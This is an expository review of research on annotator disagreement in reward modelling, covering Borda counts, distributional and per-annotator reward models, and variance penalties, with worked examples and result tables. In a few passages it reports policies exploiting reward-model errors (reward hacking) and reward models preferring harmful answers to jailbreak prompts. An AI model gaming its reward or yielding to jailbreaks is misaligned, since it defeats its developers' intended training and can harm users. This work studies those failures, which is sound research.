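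Mformer's test results can't settle which rule is better, because Nguyen and colleagues made the test labels with the same one-tag rule. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random text with the foundation above a random text without it, was between 0.83 and 0.85. This shows that the classifier has learned to predict whether any annotator would tag a text, which is useful for a warning system. But a developer who wanted to reward loyalty would be rewarding responses in which one reader in three found some. The labels also merge loyalty with betrayal, so they don't indicate which of the two a response should be rewarded for.

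### More than two responses

The log-odds result covers two responses. With three or more, one list of scores has to fit several vote shares at once, and it often can't fit them all. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, named after a voting rule, when it lacks information that influenced the labels, such as who the annotator was. They call this missing information hidden context. A response's Borda count here is the share of people who prefer it to another response, averaged over every response in the set, with the comparison against itself counting as one half.

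The proof again uses the fact that, at the best scores, a response's predicted probabilities of beating each of the others must add up to the total of its actual vote shares. A higher score raises each of these probabilities, so of any two responses, the one with the larger total of vote shares must have the higher score. If some responses win every comparison, the best scores may be infinite, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, which does not change the ranking.

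They also give a numerical example in which this ranking is hard to defend. Their numbers could apply to three answers to the expenses question: X firmly takes the friend's side, Y lays out the considerations on both sides, and Z only tells the user to consult the staff handbook.

| Response | How people rate it | Average rating | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% give it 10, 40% give it 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
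| Y | 90% give it 3, 10% give it 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Z | Everyone gives it 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

X has the highest average and beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, but Y has the higher Borda count because it beats Z by 90% to 10%. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these shares gives Y a reward about 0.15 higher than X's. The fitted model therefore predicts that 54% of people prefer Y to X, when only 40% do. Without Z, X would have received the higher reward. Including a weak response that nobody would choose can therefore change which of two stronger ones the policy learns to write.

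Y wins here because of how it compares with the handbook, and a different third response could have reversed the order. Borda counts tend to favour broadly acceptable answers, and some people will still find this result attractive because nobody dislikes Y very much.

Borda counting also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60% who love X claimed to prefer the handbook to Y, Y's count would fall to 0.40, Z's would rise to 0.53 and X would win with 0.57. Paid annotators rarely care enough about a model to do this, but an organised group that volunteered its feedback might.

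Other voting rules are possible if the developer keeps the vote shares for each pair of responses. The Copeland rule, for example, ranks responses by how many others they beat, and would choose X. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this rule needs only the vote shares, so a developer could train a model to predict the shares for each pair and choose the rule afterwards. In an ordinary reward model, the loss function determines the rule before training begins.

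The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that the model can give each response any score, and that every pair of responses is compared equally often. Preference datasets such as MultiPref have only two responses per prompt, and with two responses the Borda winner is the majority winner. The effect can still arise across prompts, when a network learns how much to reward firm answers, balanced answers and evasions in general. It then depends on how often each kind of answer is compared with the others, and on what the network can infer from the prompt.

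Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a case of hidden context in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, where annotators chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the more harmless one in others. They trained three standard reward models and measured how often each preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into ignoring its safety training.

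| Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of its accuracy on helpfulness but preferred the harmful answer a quarter of the time. In the original data, prompts that invited harm mostly came with harmlessness labels, so a model could tell from the prompt which standard applied. The researchers removed this cue by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. The results therefore show how a model behaves when it can't identify the source of a conflict, and also that some conflicts disappear when the text reveals their source.

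### How much people care

Vote shares don't measure how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and asks its users whether they want to hear about Pell Grants. These grants help low-income students in the United States pay for college. If most users come from richer families, they will prefer other content, and the chatbot will learn to leave the grants out. The majority gets a slightly shorter answer, but some low-income students may never learn how they could afford college.

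Whether votes can reflect the strength of people's preferences depends on how people choose. Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 1 unit and 40% prefer B by 10 units, and a unit means the same for everyone. If people always choose their favourite, A gets 60% of the votes and wins.

The Bradley–Terry formula instead assumes that people with a mild preference often choose the response they like less. Someone who prefers A by 1 unit would choose it 73% of the time, and someone who prefers B by 10 units would almost never choose A. The share for A is 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.00005, or about 44%, so B wins.

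The votes reflect the minority's stronger feelings only crudely. Averaged over everyone, B is better by 3.4 units, but the reward model learns a gap of just 0.25. If the minority preferred B by 100 units instead of 10, the gap would stay the same, because those people already choose B every time. B won mainly because the majority was nearly indifferent and split its votes. If the majority preferred A by 3 units, A would win with 57% of the votes, although B would still be better by 2.2 units on average.

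Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average preferences from comparisons alone. Their proof compares two populations. In the first, half the people prefer B by 3 units and half prefer A by 1, so B is better on average. In the second, half prefer A by 3 units and half prefer B by 1, so A is better on average. If everyone chooses their favourite, both populations split evenly. If people chose by the Bradley–Terry formula, B would get about 61% of the votes in the first population and 39% in the second, so a developer could tell the two apart. But this relies on people making mistakes at exactly the rate the formula assumes.

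Asking annotators to rate each response would reveal more about how strong their preferences are, if they all used the scale the same way. Even then, Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences. Averaging preference strengths gives more influence to fanatics as well as to students who need a grant.

### Majority labels and full labels compared

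To test how real reward models respond to divided labels, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, once on majority labels and once on every annotator's label as a separate example. They calculated how strongly each model favoured the response it scored higher in held-out pairs. The results below are average probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula, where 0.5 means no preference, and they measure how decisive each model is rather than how accurate.

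| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging preferences | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

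Training on all the labels made the models less decisive on every kind of pair, as the log-odds formula predicts, but it did little to separate agreed pairs from diverging ones. On MultiPref, the model trained on all labels gave agreed pairs 0.669 and diverging pairs 0.663, while the model trained on majority labels was slightly more decisive on diverging pairs than on agreed ones. The test had only 127 agreed and 178 diverging pairs, so differences of about 0.01 could easily be due to chance.

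Zhang and colleagues conclude that standard reward models strongly favor one response even when annotators' preferences diverge. The evidence is clearer in MultiPref than in HelpSteer2, where both models' preferences were somewhat weaker on diverging pairs. Zhang and colleagues also trained a different kind of reward model on HelpSteer2, which predicts each response's rating from 1 to 5. With majority labels, its predicted ratings for the two responses differed by 0.81 points on agreed pairs and 0.71 on diverging ones. But on pairs with significant preferences in both directions, the difference was 0.83, slightly larger than on agreed pairs.

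The scores may fail to separate the groups for two reasons. First, a model trained on all the labels could give the two responses in a pair nearly equal scores if it had learned that people would split over them, but it has to infer this for new pairs from the text alone, and it may not have learned how. Second, the groups are imprecise, because a single dissent among four annotators may be due to chance, and even a perfect reward model would not separate pairs that differ only by chance.

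Zhang and colleagues suggest that when annotators disagree about which of two responses is better, a reward model should ideally treat the two as tied, or at least favour one less strongly. This is probably the best option for a model that gives each response a single score, though the scores can't show whether people are divided or indifferent.

### Hate speech labels

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) made a similar comparison with classifiers instead of reward models. They used HateXplain, in which three crowdworkers labelled each of 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. They trained BERT, a small language model, in three ways: on majority labels, on soft labels, and with a separate output for each of 106 annotators, averaging the outputs' predictions.

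| Result on test posts | Majority labels | Soft labels | Separate annotator outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where annotators agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy where they disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers at the hate/offensive boundary | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that none of the three methods recovers what majority vote discards, and that developers should change the annotation itself, for instance by using a graduated scale of harm. Their accuracy figures don't support such a strong conclusion, because they measure how often a model matches the majority label. On a 2–1 split, a model that gave the dissenter's answer would count as wrong. Soft labels also mostly keep the same top answer and change only its margin, so we should expect about the same accuracy and lower confidence, as the study found. Averaging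 the annotators' outputs merges their views again, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge.

The confidence figures matter more for reward modelling, because a policy trained on a reward model responds to the size of the score gap as well as its direction. The classifier trained on majority labels was most confident in its mistakes on posts where annotators had disagreed only about whether something was hateful or offensive. These were 405 of the 950 disputed posts in the test set (42.6%). Muhumuza and colleagues see this concentration as a sign that people draw the line between hateful and offensive in different places. But "offensive" is the middle category and can be confused with the category on either side, so some concentration there is unsurprising.

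HateXplain also contains the words that annotators highlighted to justify their labels. Pairs of annotators who disagreed over the boundary highlighted much the same words as pairs who agreed. This suggests that the dissenters had read the post, though they may still have mislabeled it by mistake. The researchers did not test any reward models and present the link to RLHF as a hypothesis.

### When several responses are acceptable

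In all these cases, annotators had to name a winner, call a tie or assign a category. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked 20 people in Malaysia whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, so a participant could accept all three or none. Three participants judged the responses to each of the 107 prompts, which covered local matters such as religion, labour and the use of Malay in private companies.

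For 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the three responses were acceptable to a majority. Chua and colleagues argue that picking one winner discards answers with real support. Their example is a question about when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia in 1963. A participant might accept both years as answers, but a forced choice would label one of them the loser.

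The 79% is about what we would expect from how often participants accepted responses. They accepted 625 of the 963 they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted each response with a probability of 65% regardless of its content, two or more responses would have reached the threshold of two out of three participants for about 80% of prompts. The 79% is therefore not evidence by itself that the discarded responses reflect particular cultural perspectives. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. On a prompt about solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a pragmatic answer, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against the user's career.

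Chua and colleagues also report that choosing one winner per prompt distorted which responses seemed popular. Responses in position A won 57 prompts and those in position B won 36, although participants accepted B's responses more often overall, 220 times to 212. But 44 prompts had no unique winner, so much of A's lead may come from how the researchers broke ties.

They did not train a reward model, and a Bradley–Terry model scores every response, so it wouldn't discard the runner-up completely. Two responses that everyone accepts could receive nearly equal scores if annotators were allowed to call a tie or chose between them at random. If most annotators slightly preferred the same one, a forced choice would record a large majority for it, and the reward model would learn a wide gap between two responses that nobody objected to. Keeping all five annotators' labels would not help, because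 the annotators could not report that both responses were fine.

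## Can a reward model predict how divided people will be?

When a standard reward model gives two responses nearly equal scores, people may be indifferent between them or strongly divided. A distributional reward model can in principle separate these cases, because it predicts a spread of scores for each response instead of one number. Its only inputs are the prompt and the response, so it can't predict who will take which side, but it might predict how much people will disagree.

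### A mean and a variance

The simplest version, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, returns a mean and a variance for each response. It assumes that different people's scores for the response follow a normal curve with that mean and variance. The difference between two such scores is then normal as well. Its mean is the difference between the two means, and its standard deviation (SD), the square root of the variance, is

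SD of the difference = √(SD of A² + SD of B² − 2 × correlation × SD of A × SD of B)

The correlation matters because people who like an answer usually like a close paraphrase of it too. If each response's scores have an SD of 2, the difference between the two responses' scores has an SD of 2.8 when the scores are uncorrelated and only 0.9 when their correlation is 0.9.

Zhang and colleagues used this model to predict graded preference labels. If A's score minus B's is between −0.5 and 0.5, the label is a tie. If it is between 0.5 and 1.5, the label is a slight preference for A, and if it is larger, a significant preference. The same cut-offs apply on the negative side for B.

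| Label | SD of the difference is 1 | SD of the difference is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant preference for A | 31% | 43% |
| Slight preference for A | 38% | 13% |
| Tie | 24% | 13% |
| Slight preference for B | 6% | 11% |
| Significant preference for B | 0.6% | 20% |

A larger SD raises the chance of a significant preference for B from about one in 160 to one in five, even though the means are the same. It also makes a significant preference for A more likely. During training, Zhang and colleagues compared these predictions with the annotators' labels. They estimated the correlation between the two responses' scores from the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. The original version by Siththaranjan and colleagues treated the two scores as unrelated and learned only from which response won.

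### Five rating levels

A normal curve has a single peak, so it describes two opposed camps badly. Suppose half of all annotators rate the advice to report a friend's padded expenses 1 out of 5, and the other half rate it 5. The mean is 3 and the SD is 2. A normal curve with this mean and SD, divided into the five ratings, puts 55% of annotators at 2, 3 or 4, although none of them chose those ratings.

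Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained a classifier that predicts a separate probability for each of the five ratings. It can assign 50% to a rating of 1, 50% to a rating of 5 and 0% to the ratings between them. To measure how divisive a response is, they multiplied the predicted probabilities of a 1 and a 5. The result is 0.25 for that even split, 0.04 if all five ratings are equally likely, and 0 if everyone is predicted to avoid 1 and 5, even if they are divided between 2 and 4. The classifier needs ratings of single responses, so they could train it on HelpSteer2 but not on MultiPref, which contains only comparisons.

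Even a perfect prediction of each response's ratings wouldn't always tell us how people would choose between two responses. Suppose half the annotators rate response A 1 and the other half rate it 5, and response B's ratings split the same way. If the same people gave both responses a 5, nobody has a preference. If everyone who gave A a 5 gave B a 1, the annotators are as divided as they could be. The classifier's output is the same in both cases. The mean-and-variance model has the same weakness when it scores new pairs, because Zhang and colleagues used the correlation between the two responses' scores only in training.

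### How well the models detect divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gives a higher disagreement score to a random pair on which annotators had significant preferences in both directions than to a random pair on which they agreed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

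For models with a single score per response, a small gap between the scores counted as the sign of disagreement. For the mean-and-variance models, the measure of disagreement weighed the gap between the means against the two standard deviations, using a weight tuned on separate data. Accuracy in the table is how often a model's higher-scored response matched an annotator's choice.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
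|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, original training | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, graded labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-level classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

With graded labels, the mean-and-variance model was as accurate as the ordinary reward model and detected divided pairs better than chance. The classifier detected them best on HelpSteer2, but its accuracy was about two points lower. The original training method reduced accuracy far more and improved detection less.

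An AUROC of 0.648 is still modest. Suppose 150 of 1,000 pairs seriously divide people, about the share in HelpSteer2, and the disagreement scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread. A threshold that wrongly flags 20% of the other 850 pairs would catch 57 of the divided pairs (38%) and miss 93. Of the 227 flagged pairs, 25% would be divided, compared with 15% of pairs chosen at random.

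The figures are also imprecise. Each test set had 500 pairs. If MultiPref's test set resembles the whole dataset, only about 55 of its pairs have significant preferences in both directions, which gives the 0.615 a standard error of roughly 0.05. However, no model could reach an AUROC of 1 on these data, because four annotators can agree by chance on a pair that would divide a larger group, and a model that correctly predicts that division is penalized.

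Researchers who predict disagreement about offensive language report similarly limited success. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, trained models on three datasets, covering offensive language, hate speech and toxicity, to estimate from the text alone how much annotators' ratings would vary. The rank correlation between predicted and actual variance was about 0.3 to 0.45, where 1 would mean that the model ordered the texts perfectly. It was highest for hate speech, where each text had about 11 annotators instead of four or five. The datasets differ in other ways too, but we would expect this result if part of the error came from measuring disagreement with few annotators.

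Zhang and Çöltekin also measured whether annotators took opposite sides:

opposition index = 2 × the smaller of (share of low ratings, share of high ratings) × (1 − share of middle ratings)

If two of five annotators give a low rating, two a high one and one a middle one, the index is 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.64. It reaches 1 when half the annotators give a low rating and half a high one. One tweet with an index of 1 joked that Donald Trump would enjoy April Fools' Day because fake news is acceptable then. For texts with an index near 1, the models predicted only about 0.4.

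Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that such texts are rare in training, that careless ratings inflate the index, and that some opposition comes from the annotators rather than the text. If careless ratings do inflate the index, a good model should predict less extreme values than those observed, because a perfect split among a few people is partly luck. Zhang and Çöltekin used a small text encoder. A larger one might do better, but no encoder can recover annotators' experiences from a tweet.

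### What pairwise choices cannot determine

The poor results of the original mean-and-variance model have a partly mathematical explanation. If annotators report only which response they prefer, the model's prediction is

P(A over B) = Φ(difference between the means / SD of the difference)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A mean difference of 1 with an SD of 2 gives Φ(0.5), or 69%. A mean difference of 3 with an SD of 6 gives 69% too. People hold much stronger opposing views in the second case, but the votes are identical.

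Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove in general that adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and SD by the same positive number, leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The Bradley–Terry model avoids the scaling problem by fixing the amount of noise in advance. The problem is worse if annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, as they usually do, because the multiplier can then differ from one prompt to the next. The learned variances may therefore not show which of two prompts is more divisive. With two responses per prompt, there is only one vote share from which to determine two means and two variances, so the network has to generalise from similar texts to estimate them.

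Graded labels supply some of the missing information. With Zhang and colleagues' cut-offs, the predicted share of ties is 17% when the mean difference is 1 and the SD is 2, but 6% when they are 3 and 6. This may be one reason their version worked better than the original, though they also changed how it handled correlation.

Fang and colleagues add information about single responses instead. Two coarse labels record whether each response's quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one, which sorts responses into bad, normal and good. The share of judgements above each threshold gives one equation, and the two equations determine the mean and the SD.

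Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. For one response, 84% of judgements exceed the low threshold and 16% exceed the high one. On a normal curve, these shares put the low threshold one SD below the mean and the high threshold one SD above it. The thresholds are 2 points apart, so the SD is 1 and the mean is 0. For another response, the shares are 69% and 31%, which put the thresholds half an SD on either side of the mean, so the mean is also 0 but the SD is 2.

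| Response | Bad | Normal | Good | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less divisive | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0 | 1 |
| More divisive | 31% | 38% | 31% | 0 | 2 |

In this example, the coarse labels come from many people. In the experiments, they came from the reward model Skywork or from a DeepSeek language model used as a judge. Fang and colleagues calculated one quality score for each response and compared it with both thresholds. This score doesn't record disagreement between people, so the network can learn a spread from it only because it can't perfectly predict which category a response will fall into. The proof also assumes that the coarse labels and the preferences reflect the same underlying judgements, but a language model's ratings may not match the annotators' judgements.

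The extra labels improved the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better response is known. Fang and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on MultiPref. On RewardBench, Bradley–Terry with soft labels chose correctly 71.7% of the time, and the mean-and-variance model without extra labels 73.2%. With extra labels, accuracy rose to between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on their source. But on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the version with labels from the smaller DeepSeek model scored 58.2%, slightly below Bradley–Terry with soft labels at 59.3%.

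These comparisons can't show how much of the improvement came from solving the mathematical problem. None of the baseline models received the coarse labels, so they also lacked the information about answer quality that those labels carried from the Skywork and DeepSeek models. A Bradley–Terry model trained with the same labels would have been a fairer comparison. The correlation between the predicted means and SDs is more direct evidence. It was strong without the coarse labels and weaker with them, which suggests that the model had begun to separate quality from spread, but doesn't show that the predicted spread matched people's disagreement.

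### Scores with several peaks

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) makes no assumption about the shape of the spread. A frozen language model turns the prompt and response into a vector. Guided by this vector, a small network starts from random noise and removes the noise in ten steps to produce a score. Image generators use the same technique to turn random pixels into a picture. Wang and colleagues train the network by adding noise to known ratings and having it predict that noise. Running the network 32 times from different random starts gives 32 scores, which can cluster around several values.

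Their main version learned from 569,000 examples with ratings on attributes such as helpfulness. They also trained a version on preference pairs, which had no ratings, so they assigned 0.5 to every chosen response and −0.5 to every rejected one, and added a Bradley–Terry loss. The spread of this version's scores depends partly on the gap they picked between those two values, so flexible curves don't remove the scaling problem.

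Wang and colleagues used three measures of distance to compare the main version's predictions with the individual ratings in HelpSteer2, which run from 0 to 4. The easiest to interpret, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of points by which the predicted ratings would have to move to match the actual ones. For helpfulness it was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the dataset's overall spread of ratings for every response. The diffusion model also did better on the other two measures. For correctness, it did better on the Wasserstein distance (0.85 against 1.02), but the baseline did better on the other two.

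They also checked whether the model's scores formed separate clusters more often when people disagreed more.

| Annotators' helpfulness ratings | Share of responses with clustered scores |
|---|---|
| At most 1 point apart | 37.6% |
| At least 2 points apart | 55.5% |
| Both low and high ratings | 63.2% |

The trend is in the right direction, but the model also predicted separate clusters for more than a third of the responses that annotators rated almost alike. Since 43% of all responses had ratings at least 2 points apart, nearly half of the predictions of separate clusters were for responses with little recorded disagreement. If a developer used these predictions to flag gaps of at least 2 points, the AUROC would be about 0.59. This is no more impressive than Zhang and colleagues' result, though the tasks differ.

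A predicted spread in ratings can come from what the model hasn't learned rather than from disagreement between people. If the training data contain a correct proof rated 4 and a subtly wrong one rated 0, and the frozen language model represents them almost identically, the network will predict two clusters of ratings for each proof, even though people who can check the proofs agree about both. Siththaranjan and colleagues intended the spread to represent only differences that would remain with unlimited data, but a network trained on limited data has no direct way to separate these from what it hasn't learned.

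### Synthetic judgements

Most existing preference datasets have one label per pair, so they contain no recorded disagreement from which to learn a spread. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, estimated the disagreement with a language model. They had Llama 3, in its 70-billion-parameter version, judge each pair ten times, with some randomness in its answers. They turned the ten votes into a margin:

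margin = |votes for A − 5| / 5

A vote of 10–0 gives a margin of 1, 8–2 gives 0.6, and 5–5 gives 0. The margin is then subtracted from the score gap in the Bradley–Terry loss. Suppose the human annotator's choice scores 1 point higher than the alternative. With a margin of 0, the loss is the usual 0.31. With a margin of 1, it rises to 0.69, and training pushes the scores further apart. The reward model should therefore learn wider gaps for pairs on which the ten votes agree.

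The margin doesn't depend on which side the votes favoured. If the human chose B and all ten synthetic votes went to A, the margin is still 1, so the method still pushes as hard as it can for B. The annotator might have misclicked, or might hold a view that the synthetic votes don't reflect. Either way, the pair is poor evidence that everyone would choose B.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested the method on 150 pairs. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response, and the researchers averaged these estimates. On the 106 pairs whose prompts allow several good answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and the estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On the 44 pairs with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. On 50 pairs from datasets that the model hadn't trained on, it rose more, from 0.38 to 0.49. These samples are small, and the test compares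 the model's predictions with three people's guesses about public opinion instead of poll results.

Ten answers from one language model aren't the same as answers from ten people either. When sampled ten times, a model may vary its answer if two summaries are about equally good, yet give the same answer every time on a moral question that splits the public. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that studies disagree on whether language models can imitate the variety in people's preferences, and that synthetic votes may misrepresent some groups. They recommend the method only where collecting more human labels is too expensive.

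### Using a predicted split in training

A developer who can predict that people will disagree still has to decide what the policy should learn. These studies test four possible uses of these predictions, some much more thoroughly than others.

| Use | Tested on a reward model's scores or choices | Tested in training a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the reward gap | Yes | Only with recorded votes |
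| Penalise variance | Yes | Only with hand-crafted annotations |
| Ask a clarifying question | No | No |
| Set the item aside | Yes | No |

A developer can narrow the reward gap by converting the predicted split back into a single score. With a mean difference of 1, the mean-and-variance model predicts that 84% of people prefer A if the SD of the difference is 1, and 63% if it is 3. The matching Bradley–Terry gaps are 1.67 and 0.53. Choosing A on the divided pair therefore adds less reward, although a policy trained with a weak drift penalty may still choose A almost every time.

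Padmakumar and colleagues adjusted gaps according to estimated disagreement, but they tested only the reward model. Fang and colleagues trained policies with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. A Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels soon led the policy to exploit errors in the reward. A model trained on soft labels, which has narrower gaps, did not deteriorate in the same way. The narrower gaps came from annotators' recorded votes, so the experiment supports narrowing gaps but does not test doing so with a predicted split among annotators.

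Penalising variance means rewarding a response by its mean minus a multiple of its SD. The size of the multiple has a large effect, as the three answers from the Borda count example illustrate. X takes the friend's side, Y lays out both sides, and Z only points to the staff handbook.

| Multiple of the SD | X (mean 6.0, SD 4.9) | Y (mean 2.8, SD 0.6) | Z (mean 2.0, SD 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
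| 0.4 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 2.33 | −5.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

With a small penalty, X still ranks first. A medium penalty favours the balanced answer, and a large one favours the answer that offends no one but doesn't help anyone much. The size of the penalty therefore sets how much weight the unhappiest people get, and the annotators' labels don't determine what that size should be.

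Siththaranjan and colleagues applied a severe penalty to models trained on mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels. They ranked responses by the score that 99% of the predicted spread exceeds, which is in effect the multiple of 2.33. On jailbreak prompts, the penalty reduced how often the mean-and-variance model preferred the harmful answer from 30.5% to 20.3%. For a version that predicts probabilities for a fixed list of scores, the rate fell from 32.1% to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by two points for the first model and didn't change for the second. The penalty is easy to defend here because the responses with the widest spread were often both helpful and dangerous, but a political answer can have just as wide a spread without being dangerous.

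Two later studies tested the penalty in best-of-N selection, where a reward model picks the best of several finished responses. Fang and colleagues found that heavier penalties led to selections that another reward model scored higher. That model gives each response a single score, so the result can't show whether the selections served a divided public better. Wang and colleagues used a multiple of 0.4 and improved accuracy by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. A policy they trained with their diffusion model scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 73.6 for a policy trained with the better of two ordinary reward models. But the reward was the average of the sampled scores, which gave the policy no information about their spread.

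*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers the reward during training wherever annotations vary. It uses Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action. The annotations were hand-crafted, and replacing them with a learned reward model remains a proposal.

A policy could also respond to a predicted split by asking the user a question. If someone writes only "Pretend you are a postgresql server", asking whether they want an explanation or a command prompt would remove the reason for the disagreement. For the expenses question, the policy could ask which the user would regret more, losing the friend or keeping quiet. None of these studies trained a policy to do this, and common evaluation methods might discourage it. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model score responses to ambiguous prompts, answers that covered several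 interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, while clarifying questions averaged 6.94. Using such scores as the reward would train the policy to cover several interpretations instead of asking.

The simplest option is to set divided items aside. Wang and colleagues tested this in evaluation by dropping the 30% of pairs for which their model's scores overlapped most. On one benchmark of helpfulness, accuracy on the remaining pairs rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. They compared this with keeping every pair, not with dropping pairs that an ordinary reward model gives similar scores, which might work as well. Dropping uncertain items also raised accuracy on maths problems, where people don't disagree about the answer, so some of the benefit comes from avoiding the model's own mistakes.

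Zhang and colleagues used their five-level classifier to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades answers to real users' requests. They read the 50 prompts with the highest predicted division. In 21 of them, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse. For example, one model wrote a mature fight scene between two video game characters, and another declined. The benchmark's judge always preferred the response that complied in these cases. Another eight prompts were ambiguous. The classifier therefore found prompts that deserved a closer look, but Zhang and colleagues didn't ask people whether they disagreed about them.

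Removing such prompts from a benchmark is less risky than removing them from training. A benchmark does not need questions that have no agreed answer, but users will keep asking them. If a developer drops every divided pair from training, the policy will still answer the question about the friend's expenses, based on what it learned from less divisive questions.

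## Can a reward model learn what particular people or groups prefer?

A distributional reward model can predict that people will split over the question about the friend's expenses, but not who will take which side. It can predict a particular person's side only if developers give it some information about that person. The available methods differ mainly in how much information they need.

| Method | Needed for training | Needed from a new user |
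|---|---|---|
| One output per annotator | Many labels from each annotator, with an identifier | Enough labels to train another output |
| Jury of simulated annotators | The same, plus annotators' background data | A choice of jury |
| Inferred type, or a blend of types | Several labels from each person, linked to one another | A few labels |
| Mixture of group rewards | Several labels from each person, linked to one another | A few labels, or nothing if all groups share one policy |
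| Pairwise calibrated set of rewards | The share of annotators who chose each response | Nothing, or a choice between policies |

### One output per annotator

In 2022, Davani and colleagues trained classifiers in which all annotators share one network that processes the text, and each annotator has a separate small output layer. Everyone's labels train the shared network, but only an annotator's own labels train that annotator's output layer. With 20 annotators, the model makes 20 predictions for each new text. Developers can count these as votes or use their spread to measure disagreement.

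Gordon and colleagues introduced jury learning in the same year. Their system also predicts individual annotators' labels, but the user decides whose predicted labels count by specifying the make-up of a jury. Suppose the model predicts that response A, the private talk, would be preferred by 30% of annotators who have managed staff and 70% of those who haven't. A jury of nine managers and three others would give A about 4.8 of its 12 votes on average, and a jury of three managers and nine others would give it about 7.2. The result of a majority vote also depends on who the annotators are, but jury learning makes the user choose the mix openly, though it doesn't determine who should be on the jury.

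A jury chosen by background can still misrepresent the people it stands for. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. If only two annotators in a dataset are, say, retired women who have managed staff, all the jurors of that description will repeat those two people's views.

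Later researchers replaced the separate outputs with a short list of learned numbers for each annotator, or adapted a trained model to new annotators using a few labels. In a review of this work, Ren and colleagues note that adding data about annotators' backgrounds often helps because it reveals how individual annotators behave, rather than because people with the same background give similar labels.

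### Individual moral judgements of tweets

*Learning Moral Diversity* applies the per-annotator approach to the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus. For each foundation, the model predicts whether a particular annotator would label a tweet with its virtue, its vice or neither. The language model BERT processes the tweet, and Ren and colleagues tested two ways of accounting for the annotator.

The simpler version gives each annotator three fixed adjustments, one for each possible answer, and adds them to the shared scores. Suppose a tweet's shared scores are 1 for "care", 1 for "harm" and 2 for "neither", which give probabilities of 21%, 21% and 58%. If an annotator's adjustments are +1 for "harm" and −1 for "neither", the probability that they choose "harm" rises to 58%. These adjustments are the same for every tweet, so they can represent someone who uses the "harm" label freely, but not someone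 who sees harm mainly in tweets about the police. The larger version can represent both, because it gives each annotator a separate set of weights on 256 features of the text.

Ren and colleagues tested the models on new tweets labeled by known annotators. The table shows the F1 score of a model with no annotator information and how many points each version added. Scores are percentages, averaged over the three possible answers.

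| Foundation | Score without annotator information | Gain from three adjustments each | Gain from separate weights each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56.3 | +6.4 | +16.6 |
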